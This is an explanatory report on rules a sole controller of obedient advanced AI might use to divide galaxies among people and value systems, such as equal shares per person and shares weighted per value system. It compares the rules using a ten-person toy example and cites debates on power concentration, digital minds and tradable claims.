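# Rules a sole controller of advanced AI could use to divide resources among people and value systems

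## The controller's problem and the tests for a rule

An allocation rule is a procedure that uses facts about people and their values to divide resources or to make a joint plan for using them. Auctions and inheritance laws are examples. This report covers rules that a sole controller could use. A sole controller is a person or group whose AI lets it decide, without effective opposition, what happens to almost all resources. Writing on this subject usually includes other star systems and galaxies, which nobody owns yet, among those resources.

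Writers have proposed several rules. One gives every person an equal share. Another gives shares to value systems, where a value system is a ranking of possible futures that one or more people hold or that a moral theory implies. Others have the AI simulate a bargain among all the parties, seat delegates of moral views in an imagined parliament, or hold a lottery. Some of these ideas have a long history in economics and political philosophy, but the setting is new because one party starts with everything and nobody can force it to honor the result. The claimants may also include some who want a good life on Earth and others who want every galaxy within reach.

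### How one actor could come to decide, and why it might share

The scenario comes from forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If such systems can also do AI research, each generation may help build the next one faster, and the leading project's advantage may grow. *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a moment when the world's course depends on whichever project reaches AGI first. Its leaders could give up their power by publishing the models or passing them to political leaders, but nobody could make them do so. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* similarly warns that even if a secret project's AI turned out safe, a tiny group would plausibly hold unprecedented power, and everyone else could only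 hope that the group would pass it on democratically.

We assume that the AI has no aims of its own and does what the controller tells it. We also assume that the controller wants values other than its own to count. What should the controller tell the AI to do?

The choice of rule depends partly on why the controller wants to divide resources. One reason is moral uncertainty. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that people should be highly uncertain about which view of value is correct. They conclude that views which need few resources to be satisfied should get them, since this would take only a tiny share of what the cosmos holds. Their companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), describes ways in which a future that its inhabitants like could still lose most of its value, including having too few or too many people,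 adopting the wrong theory of wellbeing, and treating digital minds badly. A controller that follows only its own convictions would have to be right about all of these to avoid such a loss.

Fairness is another reason to share. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* calls extreme concentration of power unfair and notes that many of the routes to it, such as coups, are illegitimate. A controller that agreed might think it owed something to the people it had shut out. It might also have made promises while gaining power. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States could credibly commit to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries feel less need to race. A country that won the race after making such a commitment would owe the others what it had promised.

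These reasons support different rules. If the reason is fairness, weight depends on the number of people. If it is a promise, weight depends on who was promised something and perhaps on what terms. If it is moral uncertainty, each value system is weighted by how likely it is to be right, so a view that hardly anyone holds could still get weight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar distinction between a procedure that gives everyone what they want and one that best pools everyone's guesses about the right decision. The two procedures can produce very different outcomes. Wanting others' values to count is therefore not enough for a controller to pick a rule.

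### Whether a controller would share at all

People disagree sharply about whether anyone with that much power would want to share it. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026) makes the optimistic case. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability. Herd thinks that most people feel more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that this is nearly enough for a good outcome. He argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence could make his subjects wealthier than kings without noticing any loss himself, so even weak goodwill would be enough to move him to do it. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from a single such ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a very bad one, for instance from a true sadist, at 1 to 10 percent.

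The obvious objection is that power corrupts. Herd accepts the historical correlation but attributes it to insecurity and flattery. No past ruler held secure power. Most monarchs risked death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power, and their advisers had every incentive to flatter them. Without the danger and flattery, he argues, power "probably purifies" over decades or centuries of reflection with an honest adviser. He also argues that the great crimes of rulers mostly had practical motives that would no longer apply. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and many of the deaths under dictatorships came from incompetence.

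The essay grew out of a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). The two exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month and still disagreed. cousin_it draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Leopold was good to the Belgians while he ravaged the Congo, which suggests that the size of the power gap is what matters. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, but that did not protect them. cousin_it also argues that a ruler rich enough to indulge his favourite creatures could always design new favourites, and that he would be unlikely to accept an AI that second-guessed him, since rulers have always wanted yes-men. One commenter on the debate added that moral progress tends to come from discomfort, which a ruler with every pleasure on request need never feel. *AI centralization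 and the One Ring* supports the pessimistic view by arguing that people behave well partly because they depend on others of similar power, and that concentrated power removes this pressure.

Neither side has much evidence. Herd acknowledges this about his own estimates, and his most detailed historical example, late Russian serfdom, rests entirely on answers he got from two AI models. The claim that power purifies is a conjecture about a condition no human has ever lived in. His point about cost is stronger, though the conduct of the very rich today counts somewhat against it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts billionaire philanthropy at about $50 billion a year, which is around 6 percent of billionaires' income of some $800 billion, assuming a 5 percent real return on $16 trillion of wealth.

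Even if Herd is right, a controller would need a rule. He counts an outcome as good, roughly, if the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve, and he is content for the ruler to keep a great deal for pet projects. In the comments under the debate, he says that spending even 1 percent of a vastly larger economy on what people want would bring more material wellbeing than anyone has ever had. That is plausible for people who want material wellbeing, but to someone who wants as many galaxies as possible, 1 percent of the resources is worth only 1 percent as much as all of them.

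### Satiable and linear views

The gap between those two claimants matters under every rule. A satiable view is a value system that a small amount of resources satisfies almost completely. A linear view is one for which twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. Write *r* for the fraction of all resources that serve a view, and *s* for the small fraction that a satiable view needs. Then, measuring value as a fraction of the most each view could get:

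- linear view: *v*(*r*) = *r*
- satiable view, in its simplest form: *v*(*r*) = *r*/*s* up to *r* = *s*, and 1 from there on

If *s* is a thousandth, the satiable view is fully satisfied at *r* = 0.001 and gains nothing from the rest of the universe. The linear view is then at a thousandth of its maximum value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put such numbers on whole futures by setting extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles to define the values in between. For example, on a given moral view, a future is worth one half if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The scale does not apply to some moral views, because they cannot rank every pair of outcomes.

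Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any one time live on Earth or beyond it, all happy and free, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. On a satiable view, its value might be close to 1. On a linear view, its value is close to 0, because about 20 billion galaxies are in reach. If the others were not put to very good use, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Someone with a linear view would prefer a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this can look fanatical.

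Fewer views are satiable than it may seem, because a view can place a ceiling on value and still behave like a linear one. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the universe is probably so big that everything humanity could do would change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small change. On that view, distant galaxies are still worth having. A view is satiable only if it places a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. Even then, if the view counts goods and bads separately, a small amount of suffering far away can greatly reduce the total, however well things go nearby.

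Selfish people can hold linear views too. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses similar cases to show that great wealth need not lead people to promote the common good. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants that need few resources and spend the rest on their remaining wants, selfish or not. According to Forethought's piece on moral diversity, it is somewhat plausible that most people today care little about very distant galaxies, but reflection or new technology could change this. So the mix of claimants a controller faces may depend on when it asks people what they want.

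### When two views can share

Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would count common-sense utopia as close to perfect, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the majority make its utopia in the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Both groups then get a future very close to the best they can imagine, because the majority had no use for the other galaxies and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

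Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. In the Milky Way case, this is possible because the two groups want resources in different places. It can also be possible through a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both views. In Forethought's example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, agree with people who care mainly about wisdom to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. The hybrid could give each side most of what it wants, even though each side's favourite use of the resources might be nearly worthless to the other.

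If two views are both linear, a hybrid use of resources is better for both than an even split only when it delivers more than half of what each view's favourite use would. Suppose the hybrid delivers a fraction *a* of what one view's favourite use would deliver, and a fraction *b* of what the other's would. If all the resources go into the hybrid, the views score *a* and *b*. If the views split the resources evenly and each puts its half into its favourite use, each scores one half.

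Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many pairs would pass. They think the best uses of resources probably achieve far more per unit than almost any others, so a compromise design is likely to fall well short by at least one side's standards. Similar outlooks may not help. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both value worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other, because nobody can worship both gods in one act. Two classical utilitarians could face the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

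In that essay, groups that each have something to trade reach the Milky Way arrangement by trading with each other. A sole controller could order the same arrangement, but if it doesn't, the other groups have nothing to offer in exchange for it. The essay lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to reaching a good future through trade, since a small group of powerholders is less likely to include anyone with the correct values. Under a sole controller, the allocation rule has to produce the arrangements that many independent groups would otherwise have reached by bargaining.

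### Three tests

Forethought expects results to vary greatly with the procedure and thinks some procedures may well be predictably better than others. This report compares rules by what they reward, who can manipulate them, and what share of the attainable value they capture.

Every rule rewards some feature of the claimants, whether or not its designer had that feature in mind. If space goes to whoever gets there first, a possibility that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, it goes to those most willing and able to grab it. Other rules may favor large groups, people with unusual views, or people who are hard to please. A controller that adopts a rule because it sounds fair could find that it is rewarding something it does not care about at all.

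Recipients can manipulate a rule by lying about what they want. A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its values. This property is useful but narrow, because recipients can also manipulate a rule without lying, by changing the facts on which a truthful report depends. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine digital beings with full voting rights whose numbers grow until they hold most of the votes. People may also become able to redesign their own preferences. Threats are another way to manipulate a rule without lying. The controller can manipulate a rule too, because it decides who counts as a claimant, when the AI assesses their values and how the AI interprets vague answers. No rule can prevent this, since nothing outside the controller enforces the rule, but some rules leave less room for quiet adjustments than others.

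Attainable value is the value of the best future that the available resources could produce, as judged by a stated value system. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that value system. One can ask how each claimant fares by that claimant's own standard, how the controller fares by its own, or how the world fares by the correct moral view, if there is one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that readers who doubt there is a correct view can substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. These standards can disagree completely about the same allocation, and combining them into a single figure requires choosing weights, which is itself a moral decision.

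*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future that scores a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow, because our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher. Futures worse than extinction score below zero.

### Ten people and a hundred units of space

We can compare the rules using one small example. Ten people have claims on reachable space, which consists of 100 equal units. One of these units is the home galaxy.

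| Who | What they want | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight "homebodies" | The home unit, for a life they can all share there | The fraction of the home unit that the homebodies hold between them |
| Tara | As many units as possible for her project | Units serving her project ÷ 100 |
| Rui | As many units as possible for a different project | Units serving Rui's project ÷ 100 |

The homebodies have satiable views. The home unit satisfies them fully, and no other unit adds anything to their score. Tara and Rui have linear views, and to them the home unit is one unit like any other. Their projects cannot share a unit, so there is no hybrid good for them to find. If *h* is the part of the home unit that the homebodies hold (between 0 and 1), and *t* and *r* are the amounts of space that serve Tara's and Rui's projects, then the scores are *h*, *t*/100 and *r*/100, and every possible allocation obeys

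*h* + *t* + *r* ≤ 100.

The sum can fall below 100 because units may sit idle, or belong to people who have no use for them.

The example's numbers are simplified for easy arithmetic. The home galaxy is one unit in 100 here but one galaxy in 20 billion in fact, so the example greatly overstates how much the homebodies take from everyone else. Linear views are probably too common in it as well. In one scenario in Forethought's own toy model, only 1 person in 10,000 wants to fill the universe with flourishing, and another 1 in 10,000 has a rival plan for the same space. The homebodies are also unusually tolerant. They do not mind what Tara and Rui do with the other 99 units, whereas an environmentalist who wanted the cosmos left untouched would mind a great deal. The example does not assume that either Tara or Rui has the correct moral view.

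Unless stated otherwise, scores assume no trade after the allocation. A homebody who ends up with a distant unit cannot sell it to Tara or swap it for a piece of home. This assumption is harsh, since much of Moorhouse and MacAskill's optimism rests on trade, but they too consider a division of space with limited possibilities for trade. Excluding trade isolates what a rule achieves by itself. Allowing it afterwards then shows how much of the damage trade could repair.

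## Equal shares per person

The simplest rule a sole controller could adopt is to give each person the same amount. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of this in 1986 and named it Inheritance Day. As Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe it in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, humanity would pick a day, and everyone alive on that day would receive an equal share of all the resources in the universe that nobody owns yet. With some 8 billion people alive and 20 billion galaxies within reach, each person would get about two and a half galaxies.

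### How the rule works

The controller starts with a list of people, so it must decide who belongs on it and when the AI compiles it. Most problems with the rule come from these two decisions. Drexler's list contains living human beings and closes after one day. Another controller might add digital minds, which run on computers, or update the list every century.

Next the AI measures the resources by some quantity, such as mass, usable energy or the number of galaxies. The choice affects what each person gets because galaxies differ in size and distance. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches the same idea for a single star. People couldn't use plots of the Sun as they use land, so the sketch divides its power output instead, and each person owns one nine-billionth of the wattage. Anyone whose solar panels collect more than that must rent the excess from other owners, through a database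 that finds the cheapest available share. The controller must also decide whether to include what people already own. Drexler's version covers only unclaimed resources, so land on Earth stays with its present owners, however unequal their holdings.

The division itself is trivial. If there are *R* units of resources and *N* people on the list, each person gets *R*/*N*.

The controller also decides what holders may do with their shares. It could let them sell, lease or bequeath them, or it could take shares back when holders die and divide them again. Drexler wanted permanent ownership that people could transfer. A controller could instead keep everything in one fund and pay each person an equal income. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* compares similar arrangements for company shares. With a state fund, the government controls the capital on citizens' behalf, whereas citizens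 who own shares directly can vote them and collect dividends themselves. This difference could matter a great deal under a sole controller, because people who live on a stipend have nothing if the controller stops paying. People who own a galaxy also depend on the controller keeping its word, but they may have time to build something of their own.

### The case for equal shares

Peterson and colleagues recommend Inheritance Day for economic reasons. They expect that once AI surpasses people at all mental work, human skills will have little or no economic value, and people will need capital to have anything to trade. An economy that productive should also pay very high returns on capital, so a stake in it could support its owner well. Because the proposal hands out only things nobody owns yet, it should meet less political resistance than redistribution does. It also avoids a race to claim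 those things. When settlers can claim land by occupying it first, the effort they spend on beating each other adds nothing to the land's value.

Equal shares appeal to a controller who wants to be fair to people with very different values mainly because the AI need not compare those values. In standard decision theory, a utility function describes how one person ranks outcomes and gambles, and multiplying all its numbers by ten describes that person equally well. Tara's choices therefore can't show that she wants a galaxy more strongly than a homebody wants a garden. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that such comparisons require a further assumption to put people on a common scale. Equal shares are also strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their values, because the AI never has to ask what those values are.

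Equal division is also an obvious point of agreement, because any other division needs a reason and each party will have a different one. In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario for a safe transition to superintelligence, one participant wanted a rule that fits in a paragraph and that an average, fairly smart reader would recognise as fair. Equal shares can be stated in one sentence, but he admitted that he had no such paragraph for a more ambitious idea, in which AI would work out what people would want after long reflection and then act on that.

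People may agree less than they appear to, because they can accept equality and still disagree about what should be equal. People in a small country might prefer equal shares per country, and someone with a rare moral view might prefer equal shares per moral view.

### What the ten people get

In the example, each person gets ten units, of which 0.1 is home and 9.9 are distant. The eight homebodies together hold 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 of the home unit, so they score 0.8. Tara puts all ten of her units into her project and scores 10/100 = 0.1, and Rui also scores 0.1. The homebodies have no use for their 8 × 9.9 = 79.2 distant units, so these sit idle. If the ten could trade, the homebodies could swap distant units for Tara's and Rui's shares of the home unit. This could raise the homebodies' score to 1 and Tara's and Rui's scores to 0.495 each.

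The homebodies own four fifths of the universe but still lack a fifth of the one place they care about. Equal shares per person give each value system space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, regardless of how much it needs.

Another participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A defender replied that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than fighting over religion, and that dogmas rarely last more than a few centuries without changing. A third person thought AI might stop dogmas from changing, because believers could tell their assistants to keep them faithful, and others would copy them to prove their own devotion. If so, equal shares could fix today's distribution of beliefs in place for far longer than any past settlement has.

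The rule also takes no account of how much a holder can benefit from a share. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds might qualify because they could need fewer resources than people, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasures that human brains cannot produce. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a powerful argument for favoring the digital minds when resources are scarce.

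*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single being that benefits enormously with a great many beings whose benefits add up. Equal shares per person would treat these cases very differently, giving one share to a mind with a million times the human capacity for wellbeing and a million shares to a million ordinary minds.

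### Making more people

If the controller repeats the count, or announces it in advance, people can increase their side's share by adding to their numbers, for example by having children. Peterson and colleagues note that continual redistribution appears to reward high birth rates, which is one reason they prefer a single division. But children take decades to grow up and often reject their parents' views.

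Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind quickly and exactly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. They argue that an equal universal basic income would then fall toward the subsistence level of a digital mind, which is below what a human needs to survive, if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans and multiply until resources run short. The digital minds' votes would also give them control over transfer payments and property law.

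Suppose Tara can copy herself and her copies share her project. If she makes *n* copies before the count, the list has 10 + *n* names, and her side receives (1 + *n*)/(10 + *n*) of everything.

| Before the count | Names on the list | Homebodies | Tara's project | Rui's project | Idle units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes copies | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 79.2 |
| Tara makes 10 copies | 20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 39.6 |
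| Tara makes 90 copies | 100 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 7.9 |
| Tara and Rui each make 90 | 190 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 4.2 |

Copying puts more of the universe to use, since it moves space from people who leave it idle to people who want it. If Tara and Rui both copy themselves, each ends up almost as well off as under free trade. The homebodies end up worse off because their share of home shrinks at the same rate as their share of the distant units, which was worthless to them.

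If Rui expects Tara to copy herself, he has to copy himself too, and each of them then has to expect the other to make more copies. They use resources on copying only to gain a larger fraction of the same space. Inheritance Day was supposed to prevent a wasteful race to claim land, but an open list brings back the race in another form. The copies can also be temporary. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes someone who buys computing power, runs a million copies of himself, uses their slices of sunlight to manipulate the market, and then archives all but one of them.

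The controller could prevent this by leaving digital minds off the list. Shulman and Bostrom would resist that as a general policy. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their substrate and however they came to exist. They also warn that people have used similar exclusions to justify oppressing many human groups. They accept that minds very unlike ours may have different claims. But Tara would make exact copies of a human mind, which are as similar to human minds as digital beings can be.

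### Repairs and what they cost

**Count all copies of a person as one.** One suggestion in the online debate about dividing space is to treat all clones of an entity as parts of that entity. Tara's side would then get one share however many copies she made. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact or almost exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is a new person, this rule denies that person a share. Copies also become less alike over time. Two minds that were identical on Monday will have different memories by Friday, and after a thousand years they might have nothing in common. Wherever the controller draws the line between a copy and a new person, Tara can design copies that fall just beyond it and still care about her project. The same suggestion treats forcing one's values on offspring as a violation of their rights. This covers the crudest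 cases, but ordinary parents also try to pass on their values, and the AI would have to judge when they had gone too far.

One repair is to **make the creator share** with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates himself might have to divide his voting power among the copies. If resources worked the same way, Tara and ten copies would have ten units among the eleven of them. Her project would still score 0.1, so she would gain nothing by copying herself, and the AI would never have to decide whether a copy is a new person. Of the repairs, this one best resists manipulation. But it would leave the people who exist later with unequal shares, because a mind with a million siblings would start life with a millionth of what an only child has.

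That might not matter much at first. Two and a half galaxies of 100 billion stars each, split a million ways, still leave 250,000 stars per mind. But a lineage that started with one mind and doubled every year would be down to about one star each after 38 years. The controller might then want to limit reproduction as well, and Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways to do so: parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or they could apply for permits under a quota. Either would restrict a freedom that most people value highly. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same limits for humans who could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, and they think we probably would.

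**Fixing the list early**, on a single day as Drexler proposes, stops people from gaining extra shares through later copying. If the date is in the future, people will rush to multiply before it arrives, so the controller should choose a date that has already passed. Everyone born too late to be on the list would get nothing from the controller and would depend on gifts and inheritance from the people on it. If humanity spreads through even a small part of the reachable universe, this group would include nearly everyone who ever lives.

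One defense of an early date is that we have duties only to people who already exist, a view of the kind philosophers call person-affecting. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version has consequences most people reject, such as that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They find a weaker version, which gives some extra weight to existing people, more appealing. But that version supports giving present people a larger share, not everything. The defense also stops working once new people exist, because the view then gives them no less of a claim than the people on the list.

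Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a different approach in international law. The Moon Agreement declares the Moon the heritage of all mankind, aims to protect the interests of future generations, and calls for an international regime to manage the Moon's resources and share them among countries. Under such an arrangement, people's birth dates don't matter because no one owns anything outright. But someone has to manage the commons permanently, and in our scenario that would be the controller or whoever it appointed.

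Shulman and Bostrom's own compromise resembles the Milky Way deal but fixes the proportions at 99.99 percent of resources for super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent for humans. Humans might consider this more than 90 percent as good as getting everything, since their share would still be two million galaxies. Equal shares per person would give the same proportions if there were 9,999 digital minds for every human, but the human share would keep falling as more digital minds were created. A controller that wants to protect a particular human share should therefore reserve it directly, which means giving up equal shares per person.

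### The distribution in AI 2040

The most developed recent scheme of this kind comes from *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligent AIs and human governments then plan the settlement of space together. The division of galaxies appears only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried policymakers in Washington would find a discussion of galaxy auctions too weird.

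No sole controller exists in this world, but one could adopt the same scheme. Everyone receives a claim on space, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Holders can sell their claims, and in the epilogue some people buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. Owners may not practice slavery or torture. The scheme is not purely equal. For instance, one plan gives a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically, partly out of concern that people will otherwise spend the transition competing for position.

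Releasing space in stages gives the controller time to correct mistakes. It could also give later generations a share, but only if the AI takes a new count at each stage instead of using the original list. With a new count, people can again gain by copying themselves. Suppose the first 10 units in the example go to the original ten people, and Tara then makes 90 copies of herself before the other 90 units are divided. She gets 1 unit in the first round, and she and her copies get 0.91 × 90 = 81.9 afterwards, for a total of 82.9. A new count at each stage therefore needs a rule about copies, and the obvious candidate is to make creators split their shares with their copies.

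Someone also has to enforce the claims. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers what happens when nobody does. One trader might keep his side of a bargain for two million years while his partner cheats, and news of the cheating might take even longer to reach the partner's other customers. The essay discusses a remedy the AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing, putting conditions on every probe that leaves to colonise space so that a superintelligence on board can keep watch. A sole controller could easily impose this, but it would then have an agent in every galaxy it had nominally given away.

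### Should holders be able to sell?

To support free sale, Peterson and colleagues appeal to the Coase theorem from economics. According to the theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient outcome whoever owns the property at the start. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the example, efficient trade would put all of the idle units to use. But an efficient outcome can still be very unequal, with one person owning nearly every galaxy.

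A critic of AI 2040 on the forum LessWrong objects to letting holders sell their claims for assets on Earth. He argues that the people who happen to be rich when AGI arrives would end up with most of the universe, and the rest of humanity would become a permanent underclass. He compares the scheme to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade saw control pass to a few people. He would still be grateful for the scenario as a whole, which he ranks among the best few percent of futures he expects.

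The obvious answer is that this underclass would be extremely rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* concedes that a little redistribution and charity might let even the poor live like kings, but adds that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmos for eternity may still "feel weird and bad." The LessWrong critic replies that usable energy will ultimately limit how long people can live, and that a thousand galaxies can sustain someone about a thousand times as long as one. On that view, someone who sells most of his claim gives up most of his possible lifespan. The homebodies in our example would then not really exist, because everyone who wants to go on living would have a linear view, or something close to one.

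It is hard to say how many people would sell their claims. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion argued that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. If the world's assets are worth $500 trillion and buyers spent all of it on claims, each of 8 billion holders would get about $62,000. Many people today would accept that for a galaxy they will never visit. But in AI 2040, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, so few people would need to sell to live. This weakens the Russian comparison, since many Russians sold when they were desperate for cash. However, buyers would be richer too, and people also sell things they don't care about.

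Inequality could also grow without distress sales. *Dos Capital* lists conditions under which ownership becomes increasingly concentrated, including high returns on capital, machines that can replace all human labor, secure property rights and little redistribution. Under these conditions, patient people who reinvest their returns end up owning galaxies, and inequality grows without bound. Equal starting shares would delay this but not prevent it.

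The critic's solution is to make shares inalienable. Holders could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. He points out that the law already bars people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits.

The reply is that a ban also blocks deals that would make both sides better off. In the example, it fixes the scores permanently at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Tara and Rui each lose about four fifths of what trade could have given them, the homebodies never recover the rest of their home, and no one gains. The critic has two answers. The first is that we already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, however willing they are, because they would be selling their own future. This is a good argument if a share determines how long its owner lives, but a weak one for a homebody with 9.9 distant units that he will never use. The second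 is that nearly everyone would find some use for their space, even if they only mined it and shipped the output home. That may be right for nearby stars, but it is wrong for the farthest galaxies in reach, because the universe is expanding and nothing sent back from them would ever arrive.

A narrower restriction might keep most of the benefit. The controller could let holders exchange space for other space but not for money or other assets. This would prevent people from using their existing wealth to buy up space, which is the critic's main worry. Such swaps are enough for the homebodies in the example, who trade distant units for the rest of their home, and all 100 units are in use. People would look for ways around the restriction, such as pairing a lopsided swap with a secret payment, but an AI powerful enough to run the scheme could probably catch many of them. Renting out space, as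 in *Splitting the Sun Equally*, would be less useful here. A short lease would not let Tara fill a galaxy with something permanent, because the journey alone takes millions of years.

After such swaps, Tara could own 49.5 units and each homebody an eighth of a unit. The homebodies have lost nothing by their own standards if their wants really do stop at home, but if they later want much longer lives, or descendants in other galaxies, they cannot get back what they gave away. A waiting period would give them time to find out what they want. Releasing the space in stages would also give them time, provided that nobody could sign away a later stage in advance. People who regretted their earlier swaps could then keep their share of each new stage.

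## Shares per value system

Equal shares per person let a popular value system outweigh a rare one, regardless of how many resources each would take to fulfill. A controller who dislikes this could give shares to value systems instead. The AI would list the value systems and give them weights that add up to 1. If there are *R* units of resources, a value system with weight *w* gets a block of *w* × *R* units. Its adherents, or an AI agent acting on their behalf, then have to run the block according to that value system.

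The weights could be equal, so that each of *k* views gets 1/*k* of everything. They could be proportional to the number of adherents, so that a view held by *n* people out of *N* gets *n*/*N*. Or they could be proportional to the controller's credence in each view, meaning how likely the controller thinks the view is to be correct. The last row of the table uses credences of 50 percent for the homebodies' view, 40 percent for Tara's and 10 percent for Rui's.

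| Weighting | Homebodies | Tara | Rui | Idle units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 |
| By adherents | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 79.2 |
| By credence (50, 40, 10) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 49.5 |

With equal weights, each view gets a third of the home unit and 33 of the 99 distant units, and the homebodies leave their 33 idle. Trade could again bring the scores to 1, 0.495 and 0.495.

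Weighting value systems by their number of adherents gives the same scores as equal shares per person. Eight people with ten units each can pool 80 units for their shared view, which is what the view would receive as a block. The two rules differ only when someone changes her mind. A person who owns her share takes it to her new view, while a share held in a block stays with the old view unless the AI recounts the adherents.

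If every value system gets an equal share, people with rare views get more each than people with popular ones. Tara has 33 units to herself, while each homebody's part of the group's block is about four. A religion with two billion followers would get the same block as a philosophy with one. A controller might accept this if it had no idea which view was correct and saw no reason to favour any of them. But popularity could be weak evidence that a view is right, since more people have had the chance to find something wrong with it.

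A view's popularity is weak evidence that it is right, and how weak depends on how the view became popular. Forethought points out that conquest and outside pressure have often changed what people believe. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Dividing resources by number of adherents therefore gives extra resources to the winners of past wars, whether or not their views were right.

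### When are two views one?

Under equal weights, people can gain by disagreeing with each other. Suppose the homebodies disagree about which day of the week to rest, and the AI lists them as two views with four adherents each. The two groups now hold two of the four views, so together they receive half of the resources. They can still share a home, so their score rises from 0.33 to 0.50, while Tara and Rui fall to 0.25 each. In general, when one of *k* views splits in two, its combined share rises from 1/*k* to 2/(*k* + 1). That is a 50% increase when *k* is 3, and the share almost doubles when *k* is 1,000.

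If the homebodies go further and all eight register private versions of their view, the list has ten entries and the scores return to the headcount result of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. And if a view can be listed without an adherent of its own, Tara can register eight versions of her project and collect 80 units. She doesn't have to copy herself, as she would under equal shares per person.

Under the other two weightings, a value system gains nothing by splitting. Two sects of four people get four tenths each, which adds up to the eight tenths they had before. If the controller is 50 percent confident in the homebodies' view and then distinguishes two rival versions of it, the controller's credences in them must still add up to 50 percent.

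A similar problem arises in voting with clones, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding another clone neither helps nor hurts the candidates outside the group. Elections won by the candidate with the most votes fail this test because clones split their supporters and can lose to someone less popular. Giving value systems equal weights fails in the opposite direction because each clone brings its group another share, while weighting them by adherents or credence passes.

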